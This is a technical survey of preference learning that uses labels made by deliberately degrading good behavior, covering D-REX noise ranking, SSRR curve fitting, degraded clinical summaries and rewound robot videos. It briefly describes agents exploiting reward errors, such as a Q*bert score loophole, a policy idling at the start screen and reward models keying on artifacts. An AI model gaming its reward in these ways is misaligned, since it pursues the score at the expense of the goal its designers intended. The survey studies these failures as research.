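# Preference labels made by degrading good behavior, and what they assume

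## Preference pairs, demonstrations and labels fixed in advance

Preference learning trains AI systems on comparisons. Each training example holds two behaviors, such as two robot movements or two answers to the same question, and a label for the better one. The label normally comes from a person who looked at both, or from an AI model standing in for that person. Some methods instead start from good behavior, deliberately make a worse version of it, and label the original as better before any person or model has compared the two. These methods draw on two older ways of learning, copying and comparing.

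### Copying good behavior

A demonstration is a recorded example of good, or at least purposeful, behavior: a robot's trajectory (the states it passed through and the actions it took) or a written answer. The simplest thing to do with a demonstration is to copy it. Behavioral cloning treats every recorded state and action as a training example and fits a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, by maximum likelihood:

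$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the same idea for language models. Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The sum covers only the answer. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to respond rather than predict what users type.

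A policy cloned from demonstrations usually does only about as well as the demonstrator, as Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) point out in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. To do better, a learner needs some estimate of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, in the form of a reward function that scores states or actions. Inferring that function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, but demonstrations don't determine a single reward function. For example, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behavior optimal, including the observed one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward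 functions can fit even infinitely many demonstrations equally well.

Comparisons remove part of this ambiguity. Brown and colleagues prove that in some environments a learned reward can make the expert's policy optimal yet give the same score to two other policies, one far worse than the other. Telling the learner that the expert beats the better of these two policies, which in turn beats the worse one, rules out that reward and the constant reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out the weights that disagree with it. Seven random cuts through the space of weights would be enough to remove 99% of the ambiguity, though real comparisons are not random cuts. Some ambiguity remains after any number of comparisons because, as Skalse and colleagues note, two reward functions can order all trajectories the same way, as when one is double the other.

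### Learning from comparisons

A preference pair consists of a chosen item $y_c$, the one marked better, and a rejected item $y_r$. The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each item has a score $r$ and that

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. The higher-scoring option has a 73% chance of being preferred if the gap is 1, and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

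A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to produce these scores. For text it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For robots, the score of a trajectory is typically the sum of the rewards of its states. Training minimizes the negative log-probability of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

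The loss on a pair is about 0.05 if the model scores the preferred response 3 points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below, so confident mistakes dominate the total loss.

The learned reward then takes the place of a hand-written one in reinforcement learning. The policy produces behavior, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring behavior more likely. With language models there is normally a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the SFT model:

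$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The last term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes the penalty as a guard against reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward.

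Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by a normalizing constant $Z(x)$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\rho(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big], \qquad \rho(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

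Here $\rho$ measures, on a log scale, how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. The awkward $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Substituting into the Bradley–Terry model leaves a loss on the policy itself, where $\rho_\theta$ is $\rho$ for the model in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_c) - \rho_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big).$$

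Both losses depend on two items and their order, but not on the reason for that order. Learning any feature that reliably separates chosen from rejected items will therefore lower the loss, even one that nobody cares about.

### Who supplies the label

Human preference labels cost far more than labels from a model. The November 2026 version of Lambert's book puts a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a label from a frontier model at less than a cent. In 2023 the gap was about tenfold, with *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimating $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for one from GPT-4. Specialist work is even harder to obtain. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on summaries of clinical notes, cites privacy law as well as the cost and limited availability of experts.

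AI judges solve the cost problem, but their verdicts are less consistent when two items are close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, took 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and showed each pair to a judge twice, with the order swapped. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs with the widest quality gaps and on 66% of those with the narrowest. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B did so on 46% and 9%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts less consistency on close pairs, since a near-zero gap makes either verdict about equally likely, and people disagree on these pairs too. Brocai and Becker argue that such flips do little harm to a ranking because they average out over many comparisons. That seems less reassuring for training data, where a pair may get only one label and plain DPO gives a near-random label the same weight as an obvious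 one.

The usual recipe also tends to produce close pairs. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) observe in *RLCD* that two answers sampled from the same prompt are often about equally good or equally bad. In one of their examples, both answers help a user with something unethical. The AI judge still gave one of them a 0.577 probability of being better, which is further from 0.5 than roughly 60% of the labels in that dataset.

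A construction label is a preference label that follows from how the two items were produced, so it doesn't require a judge. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, calls this "gold-labelling by degradation" and says the label is valid provided that the change strictly lowers quality. KC uses the pairs to test AI judges, not to train anything, but the logic is the same. Degradation here means any procedure that turns good behavior, or the process producing it, into something meant to be worse.

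Construction labels differ from AI feedback, though the two are easy to confuse because a language model often takes part in both. In AI feedback, a model reads two finished answers and picks one. With a construction label, a model may write the worse answer, but nothing compares the two afterwards. Song divides the production of preference data into generating responses, evaluating them, and turning the evaluations into a training signal. Construction labels skip the evaluation stage, so their correctness depends on generation. Errors come from degradations that didn't make the answer worse, rather than from a judge misreading the answers.

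A dataset can also combine judging with degradation. In *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a dataset of questions about EU financial regulation, AI judges first score the answers of two models. The rejected answers are then degraded further, with swapped laws or articles and fabricated citations that make them verifiably wrong.

### What the methods degrade

The methods differ in where along the production line the damage happens.

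- The policy's actions. Brown and colleagues add random noise to a cloned policy and rank its runs by the amount of noise, a method they call D-REX.
- The recording. *ReWiND* (2025) takes a video of a robot grasping a cup and runs a few frames backwards from the moment of the grasp, so that the robot seems to drop it. Training then pushes the predicted reward down over the reversed stretch. There is no pair here in the strict sense, though the label still comes from the edit.
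- The prompt or input. Yang and colleagues ask one model for a harmless answer and for a harmful one, and label the first as better.
- The finished response. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write false or unnecessary details into reference summaries and take needed ones out. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) does the equivalent with pictures, pairing a good image of a person with one whose anatomy has local damage.
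- The model that answers. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, Lambert reports, the chosen answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and shows that training can succeed even when the chosen answer is itself weak.

Editing a finished response generally gives the most control over what differs between the two items, because everything outside the edit stays the same. Swapping in a weaker model gives the least control, but it produces real failures instead of invented ones.

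### Four assumptions and one medical summary

Suppose a hospital wants a model that summarizes patients' records. One record states that the patient goes home on 5 mg of warfarin (a blood thinner) a day, needs a blood test on Thursday and is waiting for a kidney scan. A correct summary mentions all of this. To create a rejected summary, one engineer makes a copy of the correct summary and changes the dose to 50 mg. Another makes a copy that stops just after the warfarin. Both label the original summary as better.

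The source assumption is that the behavior being degraded is good by the intended values. Both copies depend on it equally. If the summary's writer took the 5 mg from an out-of-date medication list, the chosen item is wrong, and training will favor the wrong dose however carefully the engineers made their copies.

The ordering assumption is that the degraded version is worse by the intended values in nearly every pair. An edit that raises a dose tenfold easily meets it, but other automatic edits may not. Rewriting 500 mg as 0.5 g changes the text but not the dose, and a program that alters numbers leaves a summary without numbers unchanged. When Mishra and colleagues asked a doctor and two medical students to check the edits in ten of their synthetic examples, the three judged that only about 54% of GPT-4's edit instructions and 33% of GPT-3.5's introduced a real hallucination. The share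 of pairs that break the assumption should be lower than the share of failed edits, since one successful edit is enough to make a summary worse, but ten examples are too few to say how much lower.

The half-length copy is usually worse than the original too, because it loses the blood test and the scan, but it can be as good or better when the original was padded. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of real charts, and one physician complained that a summary "could have been reduced to 2 sentences instead of 5 lines". The ordering is even less reliable when the task has no correct answer to corrupt. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that, in a manual check, deliberate corruption worked less well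 for creative writing than for math and code, and its main results exclude creative writing.

The copy that stops halfway mainly strains the isolation assumption, which is that degradation changes nothing systematically except what the values concern. If every rejected summary is half as long as its partner and breaks off abruptly, a reward model can get every training pair right by measuring length. Length is then an artifact, meaning a feature that predicts the label because of how the pair was made, although the hospital doesn't care about it. The loss doesn't discourage this, because with enough data the score tracks how much more often an item comes from the good process than from the degraded one. The dose edit is far cleaner because it adds only one character. Even so, if the edits kept producing unusual doses like 37 mg, a model could learn to spot unusual numbers without checking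 the record. Yang and colleagues guard against artifacts by aiming for prompts that differ as much as possible in the desired attribute and as little as possible in wording. KC includes an edit that repeats sentences, so that the worse copy is sometimes the longer one.

The dose edit puts in doubt the coverage assumption, that the manufactured failures resemble those the trained system will produce or meet. Kahl and colleagues analyzed comments on 147 summaries and found 46 mentions of missing information and 5 of hallucinated or erroneous information. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with a short context window, so the exact ratio may not hold for newer systems. One of the 5 was much like a changed dose, in that the summary described a heart-valve narrowing as moderate when it was severe in the record. But a reward model trained only on altered numbers has had no examples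 of missing information, the more common complaint.

The omissions in the half-length copy barely resemble those in real summaries. One physician complained that a summary left out a patient's evaluation for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes listed it. A better imitation would drop the sentence about the kidney scan and keep the rest fluent and complete. This would be a near miss, a rejected item that looks good but fails in one specific respect. Making one takes more knowledge than cutting a text in half, because a person or program has to pick a sentence that matters. If the sentence doesn't matter, the copy is no worse than the original. KC instead uses edits conservative enough to guarantee degradation, but reports that they don't cover soft factual errors or fluent hallucinations.

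## Ranking behavior by the amount of injected noise

Random noise is about the simplest way to degrade behavior, because adding it takes no knowledge of the task. Brown and colleagues based D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) on it in 2019. Earlier researchers had contrasted demonstrations with random or slightly perturbed trajectories, but they used a single noise level and a fixed list of features. D-REX uses a range of noise levels, which gives a ranking from best to worst.

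The goal is a policy that outperforms the demonstrator, which a policy trained to imitate the demonstrator rarely does. A reward model that learns what changes as play improves from random to mediocre might also give high scores to better play, even though its training data contains none.

### How D-REX works

D-REX learns its reward with an existing method called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX for demonstrations that come with a ranking. It fits a reward model to pairs of trajectories with the Bradley–Terry loss. It tolerates some mistakes in the ranking, up to around 15% of pairs in tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. But somebody has to supply the ranking. D-REX replaces that person with noise:

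1. Clone the demonstrator. Behavioral cloning on unranked demonstrations gives a policy $\pi_{\text{BC}}$.
2. Add noise. At every step, the policy follows the clone with probability $1-\epsilon$ and takes a uniformly random action with probability $\epsilon$.
3. Run the noisy policy $K$ times at each noise level and rank the runs (or "rollouts") by $\epsilon$. Each run beats every run with more noise, and runs at the same level have no order.
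4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX.
5. Train a new policy on the learned reward with reinforcement learning.

Five noise levels with 20 runs each already give 4,000 ordered pairs of runs, and nobody has to watch any of them.

Brown and colleagues explain the learned reward in terms of features. Features that become more common as noise rises probably lower the reward, and features that are more common in clean runs probably raise it. The model can ignore a feature that is equally common at all noise levels. If noise makes a robot's movements jerky, the model will reward smoothness even if the demonstrator only cared about speed, so the method depends heavily on the isolation assumption. Its assumption about the source is much weaker, since the demonstrations only have to be better than random behavior.

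### When the new policy beats the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues give a sufficient condition for success. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, $\hat R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The true reward is $\hat R(s) + e(s)$, so $e$ is the error. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total of the true reward, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and $\Phi_\pi$ for the discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. Then the new policy $\hat\pi$ is sure to beat the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ if

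$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \|\Phi_{\pi^*} - \Phi_{\hat\pi}\|_\infty + \frac{2\|e\|_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value.

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The right side is an upper bound on the new policy's shortfall. Part of that shortfall comes from the new policy collecting different features from the best one, and this part can't exceed the largest feature gap because the weights add up to at most 1. The rest comes from the reward error, which can shift the total for each of these two policies by at most $\|e\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. If the new policy's shortfall is smaller than the demonstrator's, it performs better than the demonstrator.

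The condition is very hard to satisfy in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of just 0.01 in the worst state adds 2 to the amount by which the demonstrator's return must fall short of the optimal return, even if neither policy visits that state. Checking the condition would also require knowing the true reward. The condition does not involve noise or rankings, which matter only insofar as they make the learned reward more accurate. It does explain why a mediocre demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one.

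### Does more noise mean worse behavior?

The ordering assumption needs its own argument. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the clone picks the best action, and $|A|$ the number of available actions. Brown and colleagues assume that each state has one best action, that $\beta$ is the same everywhere, and that the visited states are independent. The probability of a wrong action at each step is then

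$$p(\epsilon) = (1-\beta)(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|} = 1 - \beta + \epsilon\Big(\beta - \frac{1}{|A|}\Big).$$

So noise adds mistakes exactly when the clone does better than chance ($\beta > 1/|A|$). If there are many actions and the clone is right 60% of the time, a run of 1,000 steps will contain about 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and nearly 1,000 at $\epsilon = 1$. In long runs the count stays close to its average, so runs at well-separated noise levels will almost always have mistake counts in the right order.

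More mistakes don't necessarily mean worse performance, though. Brown and colleagues connect the two with a bound from earlier work on cloning, in which the loss relative to the expert is at most $T^2$ times the mistake rate in a task of $T$ steps. This bound rises with noise, but the actual loss may not. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) gives the example of a robot that sits idle for the first two seconds of a demonstration. Noise then does very little harm, while the same noise in the middle of a maneuver could ruin it.

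The better support comes from experiments. Brown and colleagues plotted average return (total true reward) against noise in two robot simulations and seven Atari games. The clone's performance started near the demonstrator's level and fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it matched a random policy. Each average covers 5 or 20 runs per noise level, so individual pairs of runs can still be in the wrong order, but T-REX can tolerate some mislabeled pairs.

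### Nine tasks

Brown and colleagues took the demonstrations from reinforcement learning agents whose training they had stopped early. For Hopper and HalfCheetah (a flat, two-legged cheetah that should run forward), both simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo, D-REX cloned a single demonstration of 1,000 steps and used 20 noise levels, evenly spaced from 0 to just below 1, with 5 rollouts at each level. For the Atari games, it cloned 10 demonstrations and used 5 noise levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), with 20 rollouts at each level. They trained each final policy only on the learned reward and used the true reward only to evaluate it.

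| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
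| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, but some of these wins are less certain than others. Each D-REX score comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by true reward, and in Hopper the standard deviation was 1,574 on an average of 2,072. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) later reported D-REX results on new demonstrations, averaged over three runs. In HalfCheetah, D-REX still clearly beat the best demonstration, scoring 1,724 against 1,129. In Hopper it did not improve on the best demonstration, scoring 1,316 against 1,319.

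The Q*bert score comes from a known loophole that allows nearly unlimited points. It counts as one of the eight wins because performance is measured by the game's own score. But the demonstrator's best game scored 850, presumably without the loophole, so it's hard to see the result as a better version of what the demonstrator was trying to do. Li and colleagues' own method found the same loophole and scored about 126,000.

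In Pong, D-REX did worse than the demonstrator, the clone and even the survival reward in the last column, and its worst game ended at −21, the lowest possible score. Brown and colleagues don't explain the failure, but their heat maps show that the Pong reward model attended to some artifacts outside the playing field as well as to the ball and paddles. Li and colleagues reproduced the weak result. Their D-REX agent averaged 1.3, while the demonstrations averaged 15.3. When they kept the noise rankings but switched to a transformer that takes sequences of 20 states and actions as input, the average rose to 19.8. This suggests the reward network was a bigger problem in Pong than the labels.

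The last column of the table tests whether rewarding survival alone could explain D-REX's Atari results. In Atari, D-REX passes the learned reward through a sigmoid function, so every step earns a positive reward and longer games earn more whatever the model has learned. Most of these games also reward staying alive. Brown and colleagues therefore trained agents on a constant reward of +1 per step, and in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert these agents beat the best demonstration. In those three games, D-REX's lead over the survival reward (between 29% and 38%) is a better measure of what the noise ranking contributed than its lead over the demonstrator. Enduro and Seaquest are stronger evidence that the ranking contributed something. A player there can make an episode last indefinitely by doing nothing, so the survival reward produced scores of 0 and 1, and D-REX still beat the best demonstration.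 The Seaquest reward model also sensibly gave its lowest score to a frame just before a shark hits the player's submarine.

The Atari experiments also needed adjustments beyond adding noise. A clone without any randomness often gets stuck. In Breakout, the player has to launch a new ball after losing one, and the clone may never do it. A little noise improves the behavior in such cases, contrary to the ordering assumption, so the lowest noise level was 0.02 instead of 0. Brown and colleagues also recorded four episodes of a player doing nothing and ranked them below everything else. Without these, the reward model often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the trained policy sometimes stayed at the start screen to get that reward. They also masked the score and similar displays so the reward model couldn't rely on them. In MuJoCo, they discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by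 less than 0.3, which made reward learning more stable.

### The distances that a ranking leaves out

A ranking records which run is better but not by how much. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) makes this its main objection to D-REX. A policy with 1% noise behaves almost identically to one with no noise, while a policy with 50% noise may be far worse. Yet ranking either one between policies with 0% and 100% noise produces the same labels.

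Human labels would restore some of this information, because people disagree on near-ties and the model learns a small gap from an even split. Construction labels never split, because the run with less noise is always labeled as better. The size of the learned gap then depends on how easily the model can tell the two noise levels apart. This helps with 0 and 1% noise, which are hard to tell apart in a short clip, but other noise levels can be easy to tell apart and still be close in quality.

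In *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) cloned a policy that generates dance movements to music, then followed the D-REX method. They also checked quality at each noise level, partly by measuring how far the generated movements were from real ones.

| Noise | Distance from real dances | Average learned reward |
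|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13.9 | 206 |
| 0.25 | 40.5 | 128 |
| 0.50 | 48.6 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 53.8 | −20 |
| 1.00 | 57.2 | −92 |

More than half of the total drop in measured quality occurs between the first two noise levels, but the learned reward falls by nearly the same amount at each step, 71 to 79 points. The reward model picked the less noisy of two dances about 97% of the time, and its scores follow the noise ranking much more closely than they follow measured quality. The quality measure is automatic and may not match an audience's judgment. Still, quality mostly fell as noise increased. The only exception was alignment with the beat, which scored slightly better at a noise level of 0.50 than at 0.25. Reinforcement learning on this reward then improved on the clone, modestly in quality and more in the variety of movements.

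### Fitting a noise–performance curve

The 2020 paper's alternative, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), tries to recover the distances by estimating how performance depends on noise. It has three phases.

The first phase of SSRR generates data with a policy trained by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) instead of cloning. AIRL trains a reward to score demonstrations above the policy's behavior, while training the policy to maximize that reward. SSRR then injects noise into the policy at 21 levels and stores each run with its noise level $\eta$ and its total AIRL reward.

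The second phase fits a curve to those totals:

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0.$$

This is a sigmoid with four adjustable numbers, which set its height, steepness, midpoint and offset. It is flat at both ends, so a little noise does almost no harm, and beyond some point extra noise can't make a bad run much worse. The curve smooths out the AIRL reward, which is erratic from run to run.

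In the third phase, a new reward network $R_\theta$ learns to match the curve. Its loss for a run $i$ with noise level $\eta^i$ is

$$\Big(\sum_t R_\theta(s^i_t, a^i_t) - \sigma(\eta^i)\Big)^2.$$

Runs at 0% and 1% noise now get nearly equal targets, and a run at 50% can get a very different one. Reinforcement learning on $R_\theta$ gives the final policy.

The paper evaluates a learned reward by its correlation with the true reward across trajectories. Its abstract reports about 0.95 for SSRR and about 0.75 for prior work, but the second figure overstates the performance of D-REX as published. It matches the average of three D-REX correlations in the paper's introduction, 0.854, 0.797 and 0.621. The 0.797 is for Hopper and comes from applying D-REX's ranking loss to runs of the AIRL policy. D-REX itself uses runs of a cloned policy, for which the paper's results table gives −0.023 in Hopper,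 effectively no correlation. For the other two tasks, also with cloned policies, the table gives 0.845 (the 0.854 looks like two swapped digits) and 0.621. The average for D-REX with its own data is therefore about 0.48. Li and colleagues also found a weak correlation in Hopper, 0.412, but a strong one in HalfCheetah, 0.900.

The data generator matters just as much for SSRR. Its best version also adds noise during AIRL training, so that the reward is trained on a wider range of states. In Ant, a four-legged robot, Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.970 for this version and 0.615 for SSRR with ordinary AIRL. A lot of SSRR's advantage in Ant therefore comes from better data in the first phase rather than from the curve.

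When an episode stops as soon as the robot falls, better runs last longer, so a constant reward per step would correlate almost perfectly with the true reward. The SSRR evaluation turns off early termination to keep episode length from inflating these correlations. Brown and colleagues tested a survival reward because of the same concern.

SSRR also worked on a real robot, which learned a topspin table tennis stroke from a user's demonstration. Its returns were 32% faster than the user's and had 40% more topspin.

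Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested in *Aux-AIRL* whether SSRR needs the sigmoid. They first dropped the noise curve and trained the reward to match the AIRL totals directly. The resulting policies did worse than the demonstrations in Hopper and got negative returns in HalfCheetah, so the noise levels mattered. Then they replaced the sigmoid with a straight line, a quadratic and an exponential. Results varied a lot between runs, but no shape was clearly best. Finally, they chose the curves' parameters by hand instead of fitting them. In HalfCheetah, the hand-picked straight line averaged a return of 4,947 and the hand-picked sigmoid 3,376, compared with 1,149 for the sigmoid fitted as in SSRR.

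Cui and colleagues conclude that the important step is forcing the learned reward to be lower for noisier behavior, which D-REX also does. This seems right about the sigmoid, but it is weaker evidence against the objection about distances. Even a hand-picked line gives 1% noise a fiftieth of the penalty for 50% noise, and a ranking can't express that. Cui and colleagues also note that the SSRR paper chose which of five learned rewards to report by checking them against the true reward, which is impossible in a real application. Their own two tasks both amount to running faster, so it is fairly easy to guess what better-than-demonstrated behavior looks like.

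### Random behavior is not the worst behavior

All of these methods treat fully random actions as the worst behavior. Chen and colleagues use the simulated cheetah to show why that is wrong. A cheetah that moves its legs at random mostly stays where it is, so its reward for forward movement is about zero. A cheetah that runs backward gets a negative reward. But running backward takes coordination, which noise destroys, so noisy runs will almost never include it.

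This is a failure of coverage. A reward model trained on noisy runs sees everything from decent forward running to twitching on the spot, and its score for running backward is a guess. A model that had learned to reward forward speed would guess correctly. A model that had learned to reward rhythmic leg movement would fit the same ranking and might score a backward run as highly as a forward one. (Playing a video of a forward run in reverse, as ReWiND does with robot grasps, would at least show the model what backward movement looks like.)

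Chen and colleagues extend SSRR and call the result S3RR, with the extra S for "systematic". They replace noise with three ways of making the imitation learner itself worse. One gives AIRL fewer demonstrations, going from ten for the best policy to six, three and one. Another shrinks its networks from five layers to one. The last adds a penalty that pushes the policy's weights toward zero, with five strengths from 0.01 to 100. Each setting produces a separately trained policy, and the rest of the pipeline is the same as in SSRR. A policy that has learned the wrong thing can fail in more organized ways than a random one, though none of these changes is designed to make the cheetah run backward.

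| Degradation | HalfCheetah: correlation | HalfCheetah: return | Ant: correlation | Ant: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best demonstration) | – | 1,246 | – | 1,559 |
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Noise (SSRR) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The weight penalty was far better than noise in HalfCheetah and had the lowest correlation in Ant, where all three alternatives produced policies worse than the best demonstration. This was partly because a larger penalty did not always make a policy worse. Chen and colleagues found that policies with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well while the one with a penalty of 10 acted randomly, although the construction labels ranked 100 last. Noise has an advantage here because increasing it moves a policy toward a known endpoint,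 whereas retraining with a stronger penalty can have many different effects. Chen and colleagues argue that probably no single degradation suits every task. The alternatives also take more computation, since each level needs its own training run.

The table also suggests that correlation is an unreliable measure of a learned reward. Using fewer demonstrations and adding noise gave nearly the same average correlation in HalfCheetah, but one led to a return of 573 and the other to 2,853. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward the behavior the reward scores highest, and a reward that is accurate on average can still be wrong about that behavior. With a single policy per cell, luck may also account for some of the difference.

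### What later work has kept and replaced

Li and colleagues keep D-REX's noisy clones and ranking loss, but add distances differently from SSRR. They assume that the difference in return between two runs is proportional to the difference in their noise levels, and train the reward model so that runs with similar noise have similar internal representations. Their theorem supports only half of this assumption, because it shows that policies that act alike can't have very different returns, but policies that act differently may still have equal ones. The added distances still helped a lot in the robot tasks. In HalfCheetah, they raised the average return from 1,898 to 4,956.

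*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also compares clean and noisy behavior, but doesn't train a network on the comparison. Instead, a language model writes candidate reward functions as code. Half of each candidate's grade is the share of noisy copies of an expert trajectory that it scores below the original. The other half is the share of trajectories in an unlabeled dataset that it doesn't score above the expert. *PROF* adds noise directly to the recorded observations and actions, so a noisy copy can contain movements that no robot could make. It leaves the last step of each copy unchanged, because that step often decides whether the task succeeded, and noise there might turn a failure into a success. Choosing among readable programs is probably less prone to artifacts than training a network, but a program that only penalized jerky movement could still pass the noise test.

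Other papers have moved away from fixed assumptions about noise. *SPLASH!* (2025), a method for long adversarial tasks, takes D-REX as its main inspiration and benchmark but warns that a curve chosen by the user, such as a sigmoid, may introduce bias. It also says that T-REX had trouble with long Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge, possibly because different stretches of a long task are hard to compare. D-REX uses the same learner as T-REX, so better noise labels wouldn't fix this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) doesn't use noise. It starts from a declared limit on how far the demonstrator may be from optimal and finds the rewards compatible with that limit. Comparisons between trajectories can then narrow this set.

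Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, doubt that performance keeps falling with noise in more complex domains, so they rely on natural differences between demonstrators instead. Their method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state and action, then uses the predictions to estimate how often each demonstrator acts optimally and how likely each action is to be optimal. Using errors that demonstrators really make instead of random ones should help coverage. The method worked in simulation even when only 5 to 15% of each demonstrator's behavior was optimal. But it assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good behavior with the same bad behavior in different proportions. It also has to query an expert at least once, because the data alone doesn't show which of the two behaviors is good. Injected noise doesn't require this query, because the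 amount of noise determines which behavior is labeled better.

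## Robot failures made by cutting, rewinding or perturbing successes

D-REX has to run its noisy policies to see how badly they do. That takes little effort in an Atari emulator, but on a real robot arm it takes hours of supervision and can break things. Recorded successes are much easier to get, and several methods turn them into failures by reversing part of a video, stopping it early, changing the instruction, or replaying the motion in a simulator with an error added.

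### Why training on successes alone overrates failures

Most of these methods train a reward model that takes a video and an instruction and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1. Labeling every frame by hand would be slow, so developers base the labels on elapsed time. Frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames gets the label $t/T$, so the middle frame gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1.

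If all the videos show successes, a model can fit these labels by estimating how long the video has been running, without checking whether the robot has achieved anything. *ReWiND* ran into this problem with frame positions. Its reward model needs some information about frame order to tell pushing from pulling, but if every frame's position is marked, the model can predict progress from the frame number. The final version therefore marks only the first frame. Marking every frame made the rewards on new successful demonstrations follow time more closely (a rank correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79), but it made the model worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts (0.71 instead of 0.82).

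### Rewinding a demonstration

ReWiND also breaks the link between running time and progress by editing the videos. It picks a random frame $i$, discards everything after it, and appends the preceding $k$ frames in reverse order:

$$o_1, \dots, o_{i-1},\, o_i,\, o_{i-1}, \dots, o_{i-k}.$$

The target is $t/T$ up to the split and $(i-j)/T$ for the $j$-th frame after it. In a 100-frame video with $i = 60$ and $k = 20$, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. Because $i$ and $k$ are both random, that one demonstration can produce nearly 5,000 different rewound videos.

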